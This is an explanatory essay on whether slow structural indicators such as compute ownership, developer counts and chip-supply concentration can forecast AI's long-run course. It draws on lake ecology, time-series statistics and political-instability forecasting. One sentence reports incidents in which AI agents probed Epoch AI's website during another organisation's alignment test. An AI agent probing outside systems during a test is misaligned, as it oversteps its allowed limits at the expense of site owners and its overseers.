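# Slow structural indicators for tracking the long-run course of AI

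## What makes an indicator structural and slow

Most numbers about artificial intelligence (AI) go stale within months, because developers replace their best models several times a year and each release changes the test scores. People who have to think further ahead, such as legislators drafting a law or researchers working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend), want steadier measures. They usually turn to structural indicators, which describe the make-up of the industry: who owns the computing power, how many companies train the most advanced models, who makes the chips and which laws apply. A structural indicator does not necessarily change slowly or predict anything worth knowing. Both have to be checked against data, and the record for AI is short.

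### Structure, events and capability

A structural indicator measures how a system is arranged. One example is the share of the world's AI compute owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI models, and these five companies are hyperscalers, meaning they run very large data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that their share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025.

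An event count is a tally of things that happened, such as the yearly total of accidents or lawsuits. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report on three incidents from the previous month, in which AI agents probed Epoch AI's website during another organisation's alignment test. A capability indicator measures what AI models can do. One example is Epoch AI's capability index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked highest in November 2026.

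An event count depends on both how often something happens and how often somebody notices and publishes it. If more companies start writing incident reports, the count goes up even when the agents behave no worse. Capability tests stop separating the best models once those models score near the maximum. Structural indicators avoid both problems, but they are less directly connected to the things people worry about. For example, five companies own 71% of the chips, but somebody still has to show that this matters for safety.

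A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and researchers measure the compute used to train a model in total FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP. H100-equivalents express the capacity of any AI chip as a number of Nvidia H100 chips, based on peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of its time. Any count of frontier developers needs a stated cut-off for "near", because people using different cut-offs can get different counts from the same facts.

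The H100-equivalent is a convenient unit, but Epoch AI warns that a single speed rating cannot capture chips' different strengths. The choice of unit can also change the measured growth rate. The world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year when measured by 8-bit speed, but the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold when Epoch AI used an index that also reflects memory and the links between chips.

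### What the indicators should predict

Four outcomes matter most for alignment and governance. The first is how fast capabilities grow, which determines how long researchers have to find faults in one generation of models before the next arrives. The second is how carefully developers behave, which shows in whether they test models before release, contain the strong ones and hold back when the tests go badly. The third is how few companies or states end up holding power. The fourth is whether governments can see dangerous development and stop it, which takes both information and legal authority.

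An indicator can predict one outcome well and be useless for predicting others. Some correlations are also almost automatic. Concentrated ownership of chips is already a form of concentrated power, so a correlation between the two is much less informative than one between concentrated ownership and careful testing would be. To judge any reading, we should ask how much more probable it is in one future than in another, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

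### Slow and fast variables

The idea that slow variables govern fast ones is most developed in resilience research, the study of how much disturbance an ecosystem or a society can absorb before it starts to work differently. A slow variable changes little over the period of interest and sets the limits within which faster variables move. *A Handful of Heuristics and Some Propositions for Understanding Resilience* (Walker, Gunderson and colleagues, 2006) draws on 15 regional case studies and proposes that slowly changing variables such as soil, sediment and long-lived organisms control whether an ecosystem keeps its character. It also notes that managers mostly watch the fast variables.

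Phosphorus in a lake shows the mechanism. It feeds algae. Farms and sewers wash it into the water, where some of it flows out again and most of it settles into the mud. Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019), in *Time scale of resilience loss*, worked with a model that has one equation for phosphorus in the water, X, and one for phosphorus in the sediment, M:

dX/dt = I − (s + h)X + rMR

dM/dt = sX − bM − rMR

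I is the yearly input from the land, s is the rate of settling, h is the outflow, b is permanent burial, and r is the maximum rate at which the mud releases phosphorus back into the water. R stays near zero while the water is clean and rises steeply towards one as X passes 2.4 grams per square metre.

The two variables change at very different rates. With the model's values (s = 0.7, h = 0.15, b = 0.001 a year) and the switch off, half of any extra phosphorus in the water is gone in about ten months, but in the mud this takes about 700 years.

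The lake's possible resting states change as the input slowly rises. Below about 0.52 grams per square metre a year, the only resting state is clear water. Between 0.52 and 1.00, the lake can be clear or murky, and it stays in whichever state it already occupies. Above 1.00, the clear state no longer exists. A clear lake at 0.98 looks much like one at 0.90, but a small further increase past 1.00 turns on the switch, the mud releases its store and algae take over. Returning the input to 0.98 does not clear the lake again. The input has to fall below 0.52, roughly half the level at which the lake turned murky.

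Something similar happened in Shagawa Lake, which received sewage from the town of Ely, Minnesota, from the late 1800s. A new treatment plant cut the outside supply of phosphorus by 80% in 1973, but according to the Resilience Alliance's *Lake eutrophication, Shagawa Lake, Minnesota, USA*, the lake had not recovered by 1981 because its sediment kept releasing phosphorus. The limnologist Stephen Carpenter modelled Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, including the phosphorus stored in the surrounding farm soil. UW–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* (2005) reports that the lake may take a thousand years to recover from sixty years of build-up.

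Ignoring a slow variable is therefore risky. The fast variables that people measure can look normal for decades while the slow one approaches its threshold. Once it crosses the threshold, its slowness makes the change hard to reverse. Walker and Meyers (2004) point out that crossing a threshold changes a system's feedbacks suddenly, but the visible consequences can appear quickly, as in lakes, or slowly, as in rangelands where shrubs replace grass.

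It is unclear how common such thresholds are. Capon (2015) reviewed 135 papers on freshwater ecosystems whose titles or keywords mentioned sudden or non-linear change. Although this selection favoured finding regime shifts, the review found little empirical evidence of them outside some shallow lakes in temperate climates. *Freshwater Eutrophication*, by Rocha, Biggs and Peterson, reports that some lakes cleared quickly once the inputs fell, while others stayed murky even after dredging. The lake example shows that the mechanism can exist, but it is weak evidence that any particular slow variable has a threshold.

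The general theory has also had little testing. *Fourteen propositions for resilience, fourteen years later* (MathisonSlee, Lade and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the 627 publications that cited Walker and colleagues. Of the 20 articles that referred to the proposition about fast and slow variables, only three engaged with its content. Another of the propositions is that three to five key variables explain the important changes in a system. Nine publications used it to justify a short list of variables, and almost none tested it.

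In the original paper, Walker and colleagues limited the claim about slow control to ecosystems. They wrote that the controlling variables in social systems may be slow, like culture, or fast, like fads or technology. AI is a technology, so we can't assume that slow variables control its course, and forecasts of political instability built on slow variables have sometimes failed. The paper also distinguishes variables that change slowly from variables that change infrequently. Chip ownership plausibly changes slowly, since companies add to their fleets quarter by quarter. A law changes infrequently, and can stay the same for ten years before changing in a single vote, with no warning in the yearly readings.

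### Level, share and growth rate

Much confusion about whether the AI world is stable comes from running together three quantities. A level is an amount, a share is a fraction of a total, and a growth rate is how fast a level changes. Suppose three companies own all the chips in an invented world:

| Year | Total chips | Growth on the year before | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 50 (50%) | 30 (30%) | 20 (20%) |
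| 2 | 300 | ×3 | 150 (50%) | 90 (30%) | 60 (20%) |
| 3 | 900 | ×3 | 450 (50%) | 270 (30%) | 180 (20%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | ×3 | 1,377 (51%) | 783 (29%) | 540 (20%) |

Company C has 27 times as many chips as it started with, but its share of the total has not grown. The level is highly unstable, while the growth rate is constant and the division among owners has shifted by one percentage point. Whether chip ownership is "stable" here depends on whether the question is about the level, the growth rate or the division among owners.

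The real figures follow the same pattern, with more noise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold, from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. The hyperscalers' share of the world total changed by eight percentage points from early 2024 to the end of 2025.

Growth rates, which seem a natural anchor for forecasts, can also shift. The amount of new AI compute sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Projecting the 2023 rate two years ahead would have given a 36-fold increase, compared with about sixfold at the later rate. The growth rate also depends on which quantity is measured. Epoch AI estimates that total available capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two figures are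 consistent because the second covers the whole stock of chips rather than quarterly additions, and its period includes the surge of 2023.

### Persistence and half-life

To say how slow an indicator is, statisticians often use a model called a first-order autoregression. Let x(t) be the indicator's value in year t and m its usual level:

x(t) − m = φ(x(t−1) − m) + noise

Each year the indicator keeps a fraction φ of last year's departure from m, and chance adds something new. Leave the noise out, and a fraction φᵏ of the departure remains after k years. The half-life is the time at which that fraction equals one half:

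half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(φ)

With φ = 0.5 the half-life is one year, and with φ = 0.9 it is about 6.6 years. Suppose a group of companies usually holds a 60% share, and a shock pushes it up to 70%. Under φ = 0.5 the next three readings are 65, 62.5 and 61.3. Under φ = 0.9 they are 69, 68.1 and 67.3, and the shock will still be visible a decade later. The half-life rises steeply as φ nears one, reaching 13.5 years at 0.95 and 69 years at 0.99. At φ = 1 the series is a random walk, and the effect of the shock never shrinks. The process has a computable mean to return to only when the absolute value of φ is below one, as *Estimation of Historical volatility and Allocation strategies using Variance Swaps* (2022) sets out for asset prices.

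Most AI records cover only a few years, which is too short to show whether an indicator is slow. Four annual readings contain three year-to-year steps, and the model has three unknowns (m, φ and the size of the noise). For the invented readings 70, 66, 65 and 64, the standard least-squares fit gives φ = 0.36 and a half-life of eight months. If the last reading is 60 instead of 64, the fit gives φ = 0.93 and a half-life of more than nine years. If it is 59, φ is above one and there is no half-life. A change of this size in one reading is well within the error of most estimates of chip ownership, yet it can determine whether the indicator counts as fast or slow.

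The errors also tend to go in one direction. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) documents that the usual estimators of φ are severely biased in short series. In economics, many studies had concluded that exchange rates take three to five years to close half the gap to purchasing power parity, the rate at which the same goods cost the same in two countries. *An Unbiased Appraisal of Purchasing Power Parity* (Cashin and McDermott, 2003) showed that the conventional method makes half-lives look too short. It re-estimated them for 20 industrial countries, using data from after the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates ended in the early 1970s. Correcting the bias gave average half-lives of 4 to 15 years, and for some countries the gap never closed. If decades of data on 20 countries leave the answer this uncertain, three years of data on AI chips can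 neither establish a long half-life nor rule one out.

Collecting data more often can help less than collecting it over more years. In *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, Perron and Shiller calculated how well standard tests can tell a random walk from a series that returns to its mean. Over a substantial range of cases, this depended more on the number of years covered than on the number of observations. Epoch AI's series on the hyperscalers' share has eight quarterly readings but covers only two years. The series starts in 2024 because Epoch's data on Google's own chips begin only in 2023, and totals based on less than a year of history are unstable.

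A more basic problem is that a series with a trend has no m. The totals in the invented table average 1,000, but the series rose past that value without settling there, so it makes no sense to ask how quickly it returns. Analysts either remove the trend first, as Batt and colleagues did with their lake data, or switch to a quantity that might have a stable level, such as a share or a growth rate. If the share is trending too, the problem remains. The hyperscalers' share rose by about four and a half points a year. At that pace it would pass 100% in a little over six years, so the trend has to bend, but two years of data are not enough to tell where.

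High persistence makes an indicator useful for forecasting, but rising persistence can be a sign that a system is nearing a threshold. Near a threshold, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and its autocorrelation, the correlation between one reading and the next, climbs towards one. Batt and colleagues found this climb in their simulated lake before the lake changed state. They also analysed a 2015 experiment in which researchers fertilised Peter Lake in Michigan and left neighbouring Paul Lake alone. The difference in autocorrelation between the two lakes rose sharply, and the experimenters had stopped adding fertiliser when such signals appeared. Instruments in those lakes took a reading every five minutes for 119 days. No structural indicator of AI has nearly that many readings, so although a lengthening half-life could be a warning in principle, it is nearly impossible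 to detect for now.

### Measuring concentration

Many structural indicators come down to how unevenly something is divided, and the standard summary is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Write each holder's share as a fraction, square the shares, add them up and multiply by 10,000. A single holder scores 10,000, and a crowd of tiny ones scores close to zero. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market:

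HHI = 10,000 × (0.30² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.20²) = 2,600

American competition authorities generally treat a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They chose those bands for judging mergers, and nobody has shown that the 1,800 threshold matters for AI safety.

The effective number is easier to picture than the HHI. It is 10,000 divided by the HHI, which gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same concentration. The four firms above have an effective number of 3.85, so they are nearly as spread out as four equal firms. Four firms with shares of 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent have an HHI of 7,300 and an effective number of only 1.4, though a headcount gives four in both cases.

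Squaring the shares gives small holders almost no weight, which is often an advantage. If ten newcomers each take 0.1% of the total from the original four firms, in proportion to those firms' sizes, the headcount rises from 4 to 14, while the effective number rises only from 3.85 to 3.92. The headcount is still worth watching for anyone who worries that a single reckless newcomer could do great harm, because the effective number will barely change when that company arrives.

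The HHI also does not reflect which firm holds which share. If the largest and smallest firms swapped places, the index would stay the same, although the change might matter enormously if one of them is careful and the other is not. The result also depends on what the shares measure. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes, so an HHI of chip owners almost entirely leaves out two of the leading frontier developers.

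## What forecasts of political instability show about slow indicators

Data on AI cover too few years to test whether slow structural indicators predict anything. Forecasting whether a stable country will soon fall into civil war or lose its democracy is difficult, but political scientists have a much longer record to work with. Their best-documented model has four inputs, most of which change slowly. It did very well on the decade its builders used for testing but relatively poorly on more recent years.

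### How the Goldstone model works

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) built the model described in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* for the Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA funds. They counted civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, genocides, mass killings of political opponents, and "adverse regime changes", most of which were sharp shifts from democracy towards authoritarian rule. Countries with more than half a million people went through 141 such episodes between 1955 and 2003. That is about one onset for every 53 country-years, where a country-year is one country observed for one year. A model that always predicted stability would be right 98% of the time but would miss every onset.

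Goldstone and colleagues therefore borrowed the case-control design that medical researchers use for uncommon diseases. For each of the 117 onsets with usable data, they randomly picked three countries in the same region that had stayed stable around the same time, and compared all four countries using data from two years before the onset. If a country in sub-Saharan Africa became unstable in 1969, for example, its three controls were countries in that region with no instability from at least 1965 to 1971, and all the data came from 1967. This matching prevents a model from scoring well merely by reflecting that Africa had more civil wars than Europe.

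After trying dozens of variables, they kept four. The table gives each variable's odds ratio, which is how many times higher the odds of an onset are in the first group than in the second when the other variables are equal.

| Input | Groups compared | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Regime type | Partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | 36.9 |
| Conflict in neighbouring states | Four or more neighbours with armed conflict, against fewer | 22.0 |
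| Infant mortality | Country at the 75th percentile, against one at the 25th | 6.6 |
| State-led discrimination | Severe discrimination against a minority, against none | 1.9 |

Factionalism here means polarised, winner-take-all politics between blocs, as in Thailand before its 2006 coup. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that factionalism was coded partly from low-level violence, so the model was partly using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues checked this by adding direct measures of unrest, and the odds ratios for regime type did not change significantly. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the neighbourhood effect runs from 3.4 to 142.

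The four inputs change at different speeds. Infant mortality changes gradually over decades. A regime type usually stays the same for years and then changes suddenly, so its changes are infrequent rather than slow. A war in a neighbouring state can start within weeks.

Adding income, inflation, inequality, ethnic diversity or oil exports to the four inputs did not improve the forecasts, and neural networks did no better than the simple regression. Because the inputs change slowly, accuracy fell only a little as the forecasts reached further ahead. It was about 80% with data from two years before the onset, slightly higher with data from one year before, and still 75% with data from four years before.

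### The test on 1995–2004

In the matched samples, the model correctly classified about 82% of onsets and about 82% of controls. Of the tenth of cases with the highest scores, 87% went on to have an onset. That rate is far higher than a forecaster would see across the whole world, because the samples are artificial, with onsets making up a quarter of the cases.

Goldstone and colleagues then ran a more realistic test. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they estimated the model's coefficients from earlier data only, then ranked every eligible country by risk using its data from two years before. They predicted onsets of instability in the top fifth of countries.

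| | Onset | No onset |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of predicted risk | 18 | 233 |
| All other country-years | 3 | 992 |

The model's top fifth included 18 of the 21 onsets (85.7%) and 233 false alarms, or about 13 for every onset. A country in the top fifth had a 7% chance of an onset, compared with 0.3% for the rest. The top fifth also included 19.0% of the country-years that stayed stable, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. Even in the top tenth, which included 14 of the onsets, only about 11% of country-years led to one.

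The term "false alarm" is slightly unfair. A country that stays in the top fifth for ten quiet years counts as ten false alarms, although it may have been in real danger throughout. Still, the figures limit the model's uses. A foreign ministry can use it to choose which 25 or so countries to watch each year, but if the ministry evacuated its staff from all of them, nearly every evacuation would turn out to be unnecessary.

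The test was also not fully independent. The coefficients came from earlier years, but Goldstone and colleagues chose the four inputs and defined the regime categories using data up to 2003. Only four of the 21 onsets were new to their dataset. The model placed three of those in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four events is a very small sample.

### Why accuracy fell

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues re-tested the model in *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019) and found that it performed relatively poorly in more recent years. Some decline would be unsurprising, because the original test included only 21 onsets and its hit rate of 85.7% could have been partly luck. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 64% to 97%.

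Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010 did not fully explain the decline in the model's accuracy. The uprisings were an obvious possible cause because they broke out in autocracies, and the model rates full autocracies as the safest type of regime. But the model's accuracy had varied substantially over time, and it peaked in 1995–2004, the same decade that Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. Bowlsby and colleagues also found similar problems in two other structural models, Chenoweth and Ulfelder's model of nonviolent uprisings and Hegre and colleagues' model of armed conflict.

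Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change. A model's coefficients record how strongly each input was associated with instability in the past, so if a new cause emerges, the model still ranks countries by the old ones. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* that mobile phones and social media may be an example, since some researchers think they helped the Arab uprisings spread. None of the four inputs measures the use of either.

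The 1995–2004 result was probably also inflated because the inputs were selected partly using data from those years. That can't explain why accuracy varied across the earlier decades too, because data from those decades were also used in the selection.

The most important finding in the political record for choosing slow indicators is that an indicator's relationship to risk can change while the indicator stays the same. Even if an indicator has a long half-life, the same reading may go with a different risk in five years' time. Someone therefore has to check whether the indicator's link to the outcome has held from one period to the next, which requires outcomes from several periods.

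### Telling where from telling when

Even when the relationships hold, slow variables are much better at identifying risky countries than risky years. *The right kind of variance*, a 2014 Predictive Heuristics blog post on conflict forecasting, notes that nobody thinks civil war is as likely in Denmark as in Mauritania. Structural models separate such countries well, but they are poor at identifying the year when Mauritania is most at risk, because their inputs hardly change from year to year. Average income per person varies widely between countries, with a standard deviation of $15,400 around a mean of $10,684, but within a country it typically grows by about 2% a year, give or take 6 percentage points.

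Statisticians make this precise by splitting an indicator's variation into two parts. Let x be the reading for one country in one year, c that country's own average over all years, and g the average of all readings from all countries. Summing over every country and year,

Σ(x − g)² = Σ(c − g)² + Σ(x − c)²

The first term on the right is the between-country part and the second is the within-country part. Take three invented countries observed for three years, and suppose that civil war breaks out in country A in year 4:

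| Country | Infant deaths per 1,000 births, years 1 to 3 | Protests reported, years 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82, 80, 78 | 10, 14, 60 |
| B | 42, 40, 38 | 20, 16, 18 |
| C | 7, 6, 5 | 12, 8, 4 |

For infant mortality, the country averages are 80, 40 and 6, and the overall average is 42. The variation between countries is 3 × (38² + 2² + 36²) = 8,232 and the variation within them is 8 + 8 + 2 = 18, so 99.8% of the total is between countries. For protests, the variation is 600 between countries and 1,584 within them, so only 27% of the total is between countries.

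Infant mortality correctly ranks A as the most dangerous of the three countries every year, but it doesn't show that year 4 will be different. A's infant mortality is at its lowest in the last reading before the war, so anyone who watched only that trend would have concluded that the danger was receding. The protest count is a poor guide to which country is riskiest in years 1 and 2, when B has more protests than A, but it jumps just before the war.

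Real indicators can mislead in the same way. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mueller and Rauh (2018) used a standard democracy score alone to predict civil war. More democratic countries have fewer civil wars, so a higher score predicts a lower risk. Within countries, however, the score rises as a war approaches, so the predicted risk falls. They also note that a widely used index of state fragility was still falling in Syria, Libya and Egypt just before the violence of 2011.

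Mueller and Rauh then measured how much of existing models' success comes from each country's baseline risk and how much from changes over time. They forecast civil wars one year ahead, for 1996 to 2014, first with the full model and then with the baseline risk removed. They scored the models by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen case with an onset a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

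| Model | AUROC, full model | AUROC, changes over time only |
|---|---|---|
| Economic and political variables, after Goldstone and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Each country's baseline risk and nothing else | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Topics in newspaper coverage | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The second row shows that simply assuming wars will break out where they broke out before works about as well as the model built on political and economic theory. The structural variables still predict timing better than chance, at 0.64, but most of their apparent accuracy comes from telling high-risk countries from low-risk ones. Forecasts based on newspaper coverage, which changes quickly, lose very little accuracy when judged on timing alone. Mueller and Rauh reduced 700,000 articles to 15 topics and found that declines in coverage of some topics helped predict conflict. Reporting on court proceedings, for instance, tends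 to fall before a conflict starts.

More detailed data do not make slow variables good predictors of new conflict. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Blattman, Dube and colleagues assembled two decades of local records on violence in Colombia and Indonesia, along with hundreds of annual risk factors. Their models reliably identified places with persistent, high violence but were poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalations. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports forecasts of conflict one to twelve months ahead in which recent violence and its spread from nearby areas accounted for most of the predictive power, and slow structural inputs added little. Slow variables are least useful over such short horizons, and these results do not show how they compare with fast ones ten years out.

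### What simple structural models still do well

Ranking countries by risk is useful even if it predicts the timing of instability poorly. An aid agency deciding where to post staff for the next five years mostly needs to know where trouble is likely. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth of risk become unstable within five years, and nearly 70% within ten.

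Baillie and colleagues built an even simpler model. They added inputs one at a time from a long list of candidates until the forecasts stopped improving, and ended up with three: regime type, infant mortality and the number of years since the last instability. Their data cover 176 countries from 1976 to 2017, with 109 onsets of instability in 5,421 country-years, a base rate of 2.0%.

The accuracy measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events because it reflects both the share of alarms that are correct and the share of onsets the model catches. Random guessing scores about the same as the base rate. The one-year version of the model scored 0.108 on the years before 2000, which guided the choice of inputs, and 0.078 on 2000–2015, which played no part in that choice. With a base rate of 0.02, a score of 0.078 is about four times what random guessing would achieve.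 The two-year version scored slightly higher, at 0.115 and 0.084 for the same periods, but guessing would also score higher over two years because more onsets fall within that window.

Baillie and colleagues take these results as evidence that the model is not overfitted, meaning that it did not just fit accidents of the earlier data. But the test is weak, because the 95% interval for the one-year score ran from 0.04 to 0.18, so the model's accuracy could have halved and it would still have passed. The model's ranking of countries held up better than its probabilities, which tended to be too high for the riskiest countries, perhaps because instability has become rarer since the 1960s.

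A comparison with a longer list of inputs is more persuasive. Baillie and colleagues gave the same candidate inputs to lasso regression, which automatically shrinks the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. It kept 11 inputs on average and chose a different set on each run. On 2000–2015, it scored 0.038 for forecasts one year ahead, half the three-input model's score, and 0.084 for two years ahead, the same as the three-input model. Much of the redundancy comes from inputs that measure nearly the same thing, such as infant mortality and life expectancy. Their correlation is −0.86, so a model that includes one gains little from the other.

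An indicator can also become unusable because its data are no longer updated. The data on state-led discrimination, one of the four inputs to Goldstone and colleagues' model, have not been updated since 2009, so nobody can run the original model on current countries. Baillie and colleagues excluded any input that lacked regular public updates, even if it had performed well in earlier studies.

### AI as a single case

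Goldstone and colleagues had about 160 countries to compare and 117 onsets to learn from. The world has one AI industry, and most of the outcomes people fear from it have never happened. With a single case, c and g in the formula for splitting the variance are the same number, so the between part is zero and all the variation is change over time. In political forecasting, slow variables were best at distinguishing one unit from another. No indicator that describes the AI world as a whole can do this, including the hyperscalers' share of compute, the number of frontier developers and the concentration of chip manufacturing. Such indicators can only be used to forecast timing, which slow variables predicted badly.

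Some critics go further and reject numerical forecasts of human extinction caused by AI. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this outcome has no reference class, the set of similar past events that a forecaster uses to estimate a probability. Car insurers can draw on millions of accidents, and physicists can estimate the risk of a large asteroid strike from thousands of small impacts because size and frequency are related in a known way. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither method works for AI, although they accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree.

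*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities lets people score forecasts of AI progress and see who is accurate. This argument works well for questions that resolve often, such as how fast capabilities will grow, but less well for rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are both perfect, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart reliably.

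Unlike extinction, many outcomes that matter for governance can happen more than once, and for those there are partial substitutes for the political scientists' 160 countries. One is to compare the several companies that train advanced AI models. They differ in size, ownership and whether they own or rent their chips, so researchers can study which of these features are associated with careful testing. But there are few such companies, and they copy one another and buy from the same suppliers, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent cases would. Comparing companies also can't show the effect of anything that is the same for all of them in a given year, such as the hyperscalers' share of compute.

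Comparing countries works better for laws, since many governments regulate at different times and in different ways. But few countries have a frontier developer, and a law passed in one can change how companies behave everywhere. The caution about the democracy score also applies here. Even if countries with strict AI laws have fewer incidents, adopting such a law may not reduce incidents in another country, because the countries may have differed before the laws were passed.

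Past technologies offer the longest records. The costs of many technologies have fallen roughly exponentially, each at its own rate, and their histories show how far off a projection of such a trend tends to be after five or ten years. Other industries provide evidence on whether competition weakens safety. However, it is hard to decide which technologies or events resemble AI closely enough. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) combined and interpreted such comparisons in different ways to estimate the chance that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, causes human extinction by 2070. The estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

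## The chip supply chain

Making an AI chip takes many steps, and at several of them a single company or country does nearly all the work. A chokepoint is a step that one or a few suppliers control and that buyers cannot replace. Chokepoints are promising slow indicators because a rival needs years to build a refinery or learn to make chipmaking machines. They also matter for governance, since whoever can withhold a step can hold up every chip that depends on it.

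### From minerals to finished chips

The chain starts with minerals. Refiners smelt quartz into silicon metal, the raw material for wafers, the thin discs on which factories build circuits. Gallium, which refiners mostly recover while processing aluminium ore, goes into lasers and some specialised circuits. The processors in AI chips are made of silicon, so AI data centres use gallium mainly in other equipment. China produces most of the world's silicon metal and gallium.

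Companies such as Nvidia and Google design accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI, using software that comes mostly from three firms. A factory then uses light to print the design onto wafers, a process called lithography. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. According to Epoch AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC controls about 90% of the world's capacity for making advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the calculating.

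An accelerator also needs very fast memory next to the logic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Advanced packaging then joins the memory to the logic, mostly with a TSMC process called CoWoS.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each of these steps with the HHI. The table gives the figures as of July 2026 and the number of equal-sized suppliers each implies.

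| Step | Leading share | HHI | Effective number | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design tools | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 | Market tracker |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 | Market tracker |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 | Market tracker |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.02 | Official estimates |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1 | Only one maker |

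Concentration is generally higher upstream than in the use of frontier AI models, which scores only about 1,150. But it doesn't rise steadily towards the raw materials, contrary to Akimitsu's conclusion. Lithography scores higher than any mineral, and copper mining, which is as far upstream as anything in the data, scores only 1,206.

The table also mixes countries and companies. The gallium index treats China as a single producer, while the packaging index treats TSMC as one. Grouping Chinese refiners together makes sense if the concern is a government blocking exports, because they all need licences from the same ministry, but it makes less sense if the concern is a fire at one plant.

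### How far to trust the figures

Gallium has the best data. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, a yearly summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS), estimates that China produced 900,000 kilograms of primary gallium in 2025, Russia 6,000 and Japan 3,000. Those shares give

HHI = 10,000 × (0.9901² + 0.0066² + 0.0033²) ≈ 9,804

which matches Akimitsu's figure. However, Akimitsu attributes the index's rise since 2020 to the end of the last production outside China, and the Russian and Japanese output shows that some production continues.

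Only one company makes EUV machines, so the EUV score cannot change until a second maker appears. The packaging score is less precise than it looks. It is the square of TSMC's 90% share, and a share of 85% would give 7,225 while 95% would give 9,025. The 90% figure comes from the market tracker TrendForce. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, and Epoch AI's estimates rely partly on TrendForce, so the two sources are not independent. The memory figure comes from another tracker, Counterpoint Research, and the design tools figure comes from TrendForce.

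The figure for accelerators is the least well supported. Akimitsu reports that one firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86% of them. An 86% share would put the HHI at 7,396 or more. But Akimitsu credits the figure to a 2021 report in one place and to analyst estimates in another, and does not specify whether it refers to revenue, units or computing power.

These distinctions matter because Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, and most of its lead came from TPUs. Google could hold this lead while Nvidia supplied 86% of accelerators because a tally of chips sold on the open market leaves TPUs out. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Google was the only direct customer for TPUs until it began selling them to outsiders such as Anthropic in 2026. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia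 sells 60 units of computing power, its competitors sell 10, and Google makes 30 for itself. Nvidia then has 86% of sales but only 60% of new computing power.

Counting by revenue widens the gap further. A buyer of Nvidia's chips pays Nvidia's profit margin, while Google pays only its supply partners, so the same computing power shows up as less money when the chips are Google's. Computing power is the better measure for judging who can deny chips to whom, and it should include chips that companies make for themselves. The estimates are still rough, since most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two.

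### How stable each step has been

Minerals have the longest consistent series in Akimitsu's data, with yearly figures from the USGS.

| Mineral | Production HHI, 2020 | Production HHI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 9,401 | 9,804 |
| Tungsten | 7,134 | 6,242 |
| Graphite | 6,292 | 6,114 |
| Cobalt | 4,865 | 5,562 |
| Rare earths | 3,768 | 5,054 |
| Copper | 1,325 | 1,206 |

The six minerals kept the same order throughout, although the index for rare earths rose by almost 1,300 points. Gallium's index had little room to rise because it was already close to the maximum. Its 2020 value of 9,401 implies that China had about 97% of production that year, so other countries' combined share fell by two thirds over the next five years.

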